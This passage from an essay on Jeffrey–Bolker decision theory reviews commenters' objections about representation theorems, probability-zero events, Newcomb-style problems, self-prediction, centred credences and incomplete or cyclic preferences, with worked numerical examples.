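Together with the usual axioms of probability, this describes how the agent's credences and desirabilities must fit together. If the necessarily true proposition has utility 0, it also gives a formula for negations:

U(not-*X*) = −P(*X*)U(*X*) / (1 − P(*X*)).

On the shifted umbrella scale, rain is worth −3.5, so no rain is worth 0.3 × 3.5 ÷ 0.7 = 1.5, which matches the direct calculation, 8 − 6.5.

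The commenter is right about modelling an agent whose credences and desirabilities we already have. The axiom works in a table with four cells, so it doesn't require an infinite algebra. Richness and austerity don't require the theorem either, since both concern which propositions the model includes. But the axiom doesn't determine which rankings of propositions come from some pair of credences and desirabilities, or how many pairs fit a given ranking. Setting the necessarily true proposition at 0 prevents anyone from adding a constant to all utilities, as the commenter noted, but the probabilities can still change, as the transformation with *c* shows.

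Mongin and Baccelli make a related criticism of Bradley, who states many of his conditions directly in terms of probability and desirability. They argue that someone who starts from preferences can justify this shortcut only with a representation theorem. Herrmann and colleagues credit Savage with not having to assume any degrees of belief, and they too need a theorem, Bolker's, if Jeffrey–Bolker is to share that advantage.

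### Is the framework more demanding than Savage's?

Another commenter suspected that Jeffrey–Bolker has the stronger conditions, because the agent must rank "a much more structured and theory-laden set of objects". But Savage's acts are structured objects too, and the number of comparisons doesn't clearly favour either side. In the umbrella case, Savage's agent ranks nine functions. The Jeffrey–Bolker agent ranks the fifteen propositions, excluding the impossible one, that the table's four cells generate, but she thinks all fifteen are possible.

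The commenter has a better case on the theorems. Bradley defends Jeffrey's theory on the ground that its representation theorems need much weaker assumptions about rational preference. Mongin and Baccelli accept that averaging is a modest axiom, but they stress that Bolker's algebra is very specific and describe it as essentially unique. This is true if countably many propositions can approximate all the others. The algebra is then the same, up to relabelling, as the regions of a line segment that have a definite length, with regions treated as the same if they differ only by a set of length zero.

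Savage's theorem also needs infinitely many states, but alternatives such as Anscombe and Aumann's theorem work with finitely many. Versions of Bolker's theorem exist for finite algebras, but Mongin and Baccelli report that they show only that suitable probabilities and utilities exist, with no uniqueness result. Jeffrey–Bolker assumes less about what the agent can imagine bringing about, but its main theorem applies to fewer models.

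Mongin and Baccelli also think that treating states, acts and consequences alike only obscures the difficulties in Savage's definitions. A user of the framework can restore the distinctions by labelling some propositions as acts and others as states, as Joyce does. This answers the complaint that the distinctions are missing, but the user has to add the labels because the agent's ranking doesn't include them.

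### Events of probability zero

Austerity excludes events of probability zero, and a commenter objected that such events can happen. If a constant of nature could be any real number in some range, each exact value may have probability zero, yet one of them is the true value.

The atomless algebra does not solve this problem, though other commenters wondered whether it does. Suppose a pointer will stop somewhere on a ruler, and the algebra contains every stretch of the ruler, however short, so that every proposition in it can be split further. If the agent is certain that the pointer will stop in the left half, then "it stops in the right half" has probability zero without being the impossible proposition. Conversely, the umbrella table is not atomless, yet all its cells have positive probability.

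The formal solution is to treat every event of probability zero as the impossible proposition. "The pointer stops at exactly 5 centimetres" then becomes the same element of the algebra as a contradiction, and "it stops between 4 and 6" becomes the same as "it stops between 4 and 6 but not at exactly 5". In support of this approach to probability, Herrmann and colleagues cite Kolmogorov's *Complete metric Boolean Algebras* (1995), a 1948 lecture that Jeffrey translated.

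Under averaging, the preference ranking cannot include propositions with probability zero. If *B* had probability zero and *A* were better than *B*, "*A* or *B*" would be exactly as good as *A*, because adding *B* as an alternative would not change the average. But averaging requires "*A* or *B*" to be worse than *A*.

This makes the mathematics consistent, but it does not show that events of probability zero are impossible. An agent who can think "the constant is exactly this number", and does not rule it out, has lost a proposition that richness required her to keep. A defender can reply that no physical agent's measurement ever identifies an exact real number, so she loses nothing she could use, which seems right for the constants of nature.

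Bolker's reply, that a person can leave out whatever she thinks has no chance, works for one person at a time but is less convincing when other people are involved. Mongin and Baccelli point out that events of probability zero matter in game theory, where a player may need to plan for a move she was certain her opponent would not make. Such events also matter for a single agent who makes decisions over time. Broome found a similar difficulty in combining the preferences of a group. If all the members rank the same algebra, they must all give probability zero to the same propositions.

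### Endless detail and limited agents

An endlessly divisible, or atomless, algebra fits one part of a realistic picture of the world: any event can always be described in more detail, such as whether Savage's swimmer gets cramp. Jeffrey–Bolker never has to treat a result as final, so it doesn't have to hide the agent's beliefs inside the value of a consequence. Herrmann and colleagues also think the atomless algebra has a naturalistic flavour, but they left the full argument for another post.

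Still, no real agent has ranked infinitely many propositions. The extra propositions need not violate austerity as stated, because the agent may never have thought of them and so has not judged them impossible. But they violate the broader rule that a model should contain nothing beyond the agent's own picture of the world. Requiring infinitely many propositions is also about as large a demand as the one Gaifman and Liu removed from Savage's theory when they replaced his events with a countable collection.

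London and Mohseni handle this with two algebras. The complete, atomless one belongs to an ideal agent who has already considered everything. The agents they study start with a coarser part of it and can split an act into more specific acts when they reflect. Suppose the arborist values "divide the orange" at 5. She expects reflection to reveal two equally probable ways of dividing it, one worth 8 and the other worth 2, though she doesn't yet know which is which. The average is still 5, but after reflecting she can choose the one worth 8.

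Their main theorem generalises this example. It assumes that the agent does not expect reflection to raise or lower the act's average value, that she thinks the more specific acts may differ in value, and that reflecting does not itself reduce her utility. If each round of reflection does reduce her utility by a fixed amount, and the expected gains shrink towards zero, she should continue as long as the next expected gain is at least that amount. The paper also applies the idea to conflicts between two people, where splitting one player's act into more specific acts can reveal a version that both players prefer, even if the original game looked like pure conflict.

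These results assume that further detail is available, but the agent does not have to rank all of it in advance. They also take her credences and utilities as given. (A footnote in the paper states the uniqueness of P and U more strongly than Bolker's theorem allows, but the proofs do not rely on the stronger claim.) When her coarse algebra is finite, Bolker's theorem does not apply to it, so her own preferences need not determine her credences. For such an agent, the desirability axiom is the more useful part of the framework, and Bolker's theorem describes an ideal that she can approach by thinking in more detail.

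## Disputed cases: counterfactuals, self-prediction and memory loss

### What would have happened otherwise

People often think about counterfactuals, such as how things would have gone if they had acted differently. But they know they didn't act differently, and under austerity an agent leaves out of her model whatever she is certain won't happen. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* therefore suspected that austerity has "a weird relationship with counterfactuals".

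A defender of the post replied that this is a virtue, because much useful counterfactual thinking is really about the future. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one holding $100 and the other nothing, and learns after each choice what was in both. She enters room A, finds it empty and thinks, "I should have entered room B." According to the defender, the useful part of this regret is a lesson for later rounds.

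Suppose, for example, she believes that the organiser favours one side and puts the money there 80 per cent of the time, but she starts with no idea which side it is. After learning that the money was in B, she is 80 per cent sure that the organiser favours B. Her credence that the money will be in B next time is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so B is now worth $68 to her and A is worth $32. This calculation doesn't refer to a past in which she entered B.

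The defender admitted that some counterfactuals resist this treatment. A man who regrets not visiting a dying friend isn't preparing for the next round.

Austerity poses no problem for a choice that is still open, since the agent thinks each act possible. But the causal rule can still require her to consider possibilities outside her own model. Suppose, in the smoking example, she believes that everyone with the gene smokes. To evaluate abstaining by the causal rule, she holds her probability of having the gene fixed and supposes that she abstains. She therefore gives weight to having the gene and abstaining, a combination she thinks impossible. The defender conceded that some versions of causal decision theory violate a strict reading of austerity, but added that Savage's framework still requires far more impossibilities.

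### Transparent Newcomb and counterfactual mugging

The commenter replied with two harder problems. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor puts $1,000 in one box and either $1 million or nothing in another. In the transparent version, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing, and the predictor has put in the million only if it predicted that she would leave the $1,000 behind after seeing the million. If she sees the million, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000, so she should take both under either the evidential or the causal rule.

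However, people who reason this way rarely see a full box. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, someone disposed to take both boxes wins an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Someone disposed to leave the thousand whenever she sees the million wins about $990,000 on average.

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would have paid on tails. Once the coin has landed tails, paying costs her $100 and brings her nothing, yet before the toss a firm disposition to pay had an expected value of 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950.

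The commenter asked whether an austere agent would get no more than $1,000 from her first transparent Newcomb problem and then learn to adopt something closer to updateless decision theory. Under that theory, an agent follows the plan that looked best before she received her evidence. The result would be "something like son-of-CDT", a nickname for whatever rule a causal decision theorist would choose if she could rewrite herself. The thread contains no answer.

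The commenter's description seems right for repeated problems. If another mugging lies ahead, paying today is worthwhile if it raises the chance that the predictor will count her as a payer by more than about two percentage points (100 ÷ 4,950 ≈ 0.02). But in a single mugging, or the last of a series, there is no later round in which learning could help. Any reason she has to pay must then come from what would have happened if the coin had landed heads, and the two-room reading includes no substitute for that.

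She could also commit to paying before the toss. Both results are still possible then, so a Jeffrey–Bolker model contains them and can value the commitment at $4,950. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls it uncontroversial that someone who can commit to taking one box before the prediction should do so. By committing, he means turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan. The dispute is about an agent who made no such commitment and now has the million in front of her.

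Under functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, she should leave the thousand. She chooses as if she were settling the output of her decision procedure everywhere, including in the predictor's model of her. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls this advice "insane". Schwarz also notes that to evaluate an option she won't take, she has to suppose that her procedure has an output it does not have, which is a mathematical falsehood. An austere model can't contain that supposition. Schwarz asks why she doesn't suppose instead that she is the kind of agent who chooses that option. This is an ordinary proposition that might be true, so a Jeffrey–Bolker algebra can contain it. The averages of $11,000 and $990,000 are roughly the desirabilities of two such propositions before she looks into the boxes.

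So the framework can express what is attractive about leaving the thousand, and the decision rule determines which evaluation should guide her. But austerity isn't neutral between the rules. Once she sees the coin land tails, heads has probability zero and drops out of her algebra. An updateless agent must keep using her old credences, so her model must still include heads, which she now knows is false. The defender regarded counterfactuals as useful shortcuts for learning, but an updateless agent's only reason for paying is a counterfactual.

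The case is stranger if the agent is certain that the predictor never errs. Once she sees the million, she is certain that she will leave the thousand. Taking both boxes then has probability zero, so austerity rules it out as an option before she has chosen.

### Credences about one's own acts

Isaac Levi would have blamed this result on letting the agent predict her own choice. He held that "deliberation crowds out prediction", and in the 1970s the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn made it a principle that a decision model should contain no probabilities for the acts under consideration. If they are right, richness requires credences that an agent cannot sensibly have while deciding.

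One argument for their view comes from betting. The price someone will pay for a bet is supposed to reveal her credence, but a bet on her own act also gives her a reason to perform it. In the umbrella case, leaving the umbrella is worth 7 and taking it is worth 6. If a bet pays 2 when she takes the umbrella, she should pay up to 1 for it, because she can then take the umbrella and collect. Dividing the price by the prize gives a credence of 0.5. If the bet pays 10, she should pay up to 9, which gives a credence of 0.9. The implied credence changes with the prize, so the price can't be measuring how likely she thought she was to take the umbrella.

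James Joyce and Alan Hájek defend such credences. The title of Hájek's *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016) reverses Levi's slogan. On their view, the betting example shows only that bets are a poor way to measure these credences, just as a thermometer that warms the water doesn't prove that the water had no temperature. Joyce adds that beliefs about one's own acts are unusual because they can supply their own evidence. An agent's decision to leave the umbrella, for example, is a very good reason for her to think she will leave it. Joyce and Hájek's view seems better, at least for the richness test, because people who are still deciding whether to have dessert often know that they will probably give in.

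Spohn has a point about these credences, because under the evidential rule the umbrella agent compares 6 with 7 however likely she thinks each act is.

Under the causal rule, what the agent should do can depend on her credence about what she will do. In an old example, Death predicts whether she will go to Aleppo or Damascus and waits for her there, and he predicts very well. If she is 80 per cent sure that she will go to Aleppo, the causal rule puts her chance of surviving in Damascus at about 80 per cent, so she should go there. But as she becomes confident that she will go to Damascus, Aleppo starts to look safer. Levi's supporters can take this as a reason to ban credences about one's own acts. Joyce treats it as a normal part of deliberation, which continues until her credences settle, here at about 50–50.

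A harder difficulty arises when the agent becomes certain that she will leave the umbrella. "I take the umbrella" then has probability zero, so Jeffrey–Bolker leaves its desirability undefined. Her reason for leaving the umbrella was that leaving it had a desirability of 7 and taking it had a desirability of 6, but she can no longer make that comparison. Levi raised a related worry that an agent who is sure she will choose rationally, and has worked out which option is best, would have only one option left.

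She could keep a little doubt. With a credence of 0.001 in taking the umbrella, v is 0.006 and the quotient is still 6. But it matters what she is doubtful about. If she thinks she would take the umbrella only absent-mindedly, and would then also leave it on the bus, its desirability might be 2. That is a sound estimate of how good the news would be, but not of what she would get by taking the umbrella on purpose. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* describes a similar problem for agents that reason by formal proof. An agent who can prove that she will take $5 rather than $10 can also prove that if she takes the $10 she gets nothing, since in logic any "if" statement with a false first half is true.

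Part of the problem is that *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defines austerity in two different ways. The verbal definition excludes what the agent is certain *cannot* happen, while the formal one excludes whatever has probability zero, including things she thinks she could do but is certain she won't. The account of control that Herrmann thinks the framework needs might explain why taking the umbrella remains up to her. But the algebra would still have to contain that act, so either an agent must never be completely certain of her choice, or the rule that possible things have positive probability must be dropped.

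### The seven envelopes and "today"

Another commenter objected to richness with a seven-day experiment. Every day the agent wakes and chooses between two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other empty, and then the experimenters erase her memory of the choice. On day one they place the money at random. On each later day they put it in the envelope she did not pick the day before. She has no way to randomise. The case raises the question of whether the model must include her credence that "today the money is in envelope 1".

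Herrmann said that it must if she has a credence, and suggested that she might settle on 0.5. The commenter replied that with a credence of 0.5 she would expect $350 from picking envelope 1 every day, but she can win only on day one. A credence of 1/7 does no better, because she would then switch to envelope 2 and the money would nearly always be in envelope 1. The commenter concluded that no credence is coherent, because the sentence is true on some days and false on others within a single run of the experiment, so it isn't an event that can have a probability.

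The arithmetic doesn't support this. With no memory and no randomiser, the agent will presumably choose the same way every day. If she always picks envelope 1, she wins on day one with probability 1/2 and never again, so her expected winnings total $50. On a day chosen at random, her chance of winning is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14. The same is true if she always picks envelope 2.

| What she does each day | Chance that the money is in envelope 1 | Chance that she wins | Expected total |
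|---|---|---|---|
| picks envelope 1 | 1/14 | 1/14 | $50 |
| picks envelope 2 | 13/14 | 1/14 | $50 |
| tosses a coin (not allowed) | 1/2 | 1/2 | $350 |

If she has no idea which envelope she will pick, her overall credence that the money is in envelope 1 is the average of 1/14 and 13/14, so 0.5 is coherent after all. The mistake was to multiply it by the prize as if the money's location were independent of her choice. That calculation would be right for someone who chose by tossing a coin, which is why the experiment has to forbid coin tosses. Jeffrey–Bolker can represent the dependence directly, because her choice and the money's location are propositions in the same algebra.

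Under the evidential rule, she is indifferent between the envelopes and can stop deliberating. The causal rule has the same problem it had in the Death case. The experimenters have already placed today's money, so the surer she is that she always picks envelope 1, the better envelope 2 looks. This puzzle about the causal rule would remain however we interpreted the word "today".

Daniel Herrmann agreed that the calculation needs a meaning for that word, and suggested building on Matthias Hild's work on credences indexed to times and then adding centred worlds. A centred world is a possible world together with a position in it, such as a particular person on a particular day. For an agent who always picks envelope 1, there are two possible worlds, depending on where the money starts, with seven days in each. "Today the money is in envelope 1" is true at exactly one of these fourteen positions.

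The commenter called centred worlds "deeply flawed" and held that nobody can formalise "today" in such a case. But as Schwarz explains, a centred proposition differs from an ordinary one because it can change from true to false within one world. This is no more contradictory than "it is raining here" being true in one town and false in the next.

To support the charge, the commenter cited the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how sure should she be that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" answer 1/3, since over many runs a third of awakenings follow heads. "Halfers" answer 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake.

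Both sides usually accept that, given tails, Monday and Tuesday are equally likely. The commenter argued that the chance of at least one Monday awakening, given tails, would then be 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4, although such an awakening is certain, and that someone could exploit the gap to take Beauty's money. But squaring 1/2 treats the two awakenings as independent, and they aren't, because on tails one is on Monday and the other on Tuesday. Similarly, if a dealer deals a red card to one of two players and a black card to the other, each has a 1/2 chance of holding the red card, and the chance that at least one of them holds it is 1.

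Centred beliefs need a new rule for learning. Normally an agent conditionalises, which means she rules out whatever her evidence excludes and rescales the rest of her credences. This can never raise a credence from zero, but on Sunday Beauty gives zero credence to "today is Monday", and a day later it may be true. Chris Meacham and Schwarz proposed a replacement rule. Schwarz showed that, under the usual idealisations, an agent is safe from any series of bets over time that guarantees a loss if and only if she follows this rule. Austerity removes "today is Monday" from Beauty's algebra on Sunday, so it similarly needs a way to put the proposition back.

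Some philosophers share part of the commenter's distrust. *Against Self-Location* (2024) separates uncertainty about which possible world is actual from "pure" uncertainty about one's position within a world, and argues that rationality never requires a particular credence in the pure case. The envelope experiment mixes the two, and the figure of 1/14 depends on treating the seven days as equally likely. The expected total of $50 does not, because it is calculated for the uncentred proposition "I pick envelope 1 every day". An agent could therefore decide well without any credence about today. But on waking she will surely wonder where the money is, and richness is a test of whether the model includes the beliefs she has. Herrmann did not claim that those beliefs must be well founded.

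### Incomplete and cyclic preferences

Real agents often have no preference between two things, or have circular preferences. A commenter asked whether Jeffrey–Bolker could describe agents that begin this way and later make themselves rational. The standard axioms exclude both missing and circular preferences. Herrmann replied that one can weaken the axioms and still have the agent rank only propositions, which would preserve much of the framework's appeal to a naturalist.

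Theorists have already done much of the work on incomplete preferences. Herrmann recommended Richard Bradley's paper *Revising Incomplete Attitudes*, which uses propositions throughout, discusses ignorance as one source of incompleteness, and studies how imprecise attitudes should change. The 2015 draft of Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* separately discusses uncertainty about how good things are and uncertainty about what an option would lead to.

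A common approach represents the agent by a set of credence and utility functions and lets her prefer one thing to another only when every member of the set agrees. If the umbrella agent can say only that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.5, leaving the umbrella is worth between 5 and 8 and taking it is worth 6, so she has no preference. If a forecast narrows the range to between 0.2 and 0.35, leaving it is worth at least 6.5 and she prefers that. (The alternative pairs in Bolker's theorem, by contrast, all give the same ranking.) On this approach, an agent can become more complete by learning, which is part of what the commenter asked for.

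Cyclic preferences are harder to handle. Someone who prefers *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A* may pay a little for each swap and end up where she began, with less money. No desirability function can represent her preferences, because U(*A*) would have to be greater than itself. Bradley's paper doesn't help, since it assumes that preferences never form a cycle. Herrmann pointed to Broome's work on combining the preferences of a group, where disagreement can produce the same structure. If three voters rank the options *ABC*, *BCA* and *CAB*, majorities prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C* and *C* to *A*. But Broome's theorem concerns groups whose combined preferences are coherent. Herrmann also mentioned a paper by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane on measuring degrees of incoherence, and said that he knew of no Jeffrey–Bolker treatment of cycles outside group choice theory.

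The commenter hinted at what one might look like by mentioning the mathematics of potentials. One could record how strongly the agent prefers each option to another, instead of giving each option a number. Suppose she prefers *A* to *B* by 3, *B* to *C* by 2 and *C* to *A* by 1. A coherent agent's three numbers would sum to zero, but hers sum to 6. Subtracting 2 from each leaves 1, 0 and −1, which describes a coherent agent who likes *A* best and is indifferent between *B* and *C*. An agent who wanted to become coherent could keep this part of her preferences and discard the rest. To apply the idea to Jeffrey–Bolker, someone would have to work out how strongly she should prefer "*A* or *B*" to *C*, which for coherent agents follows from averaging and the probabilities.
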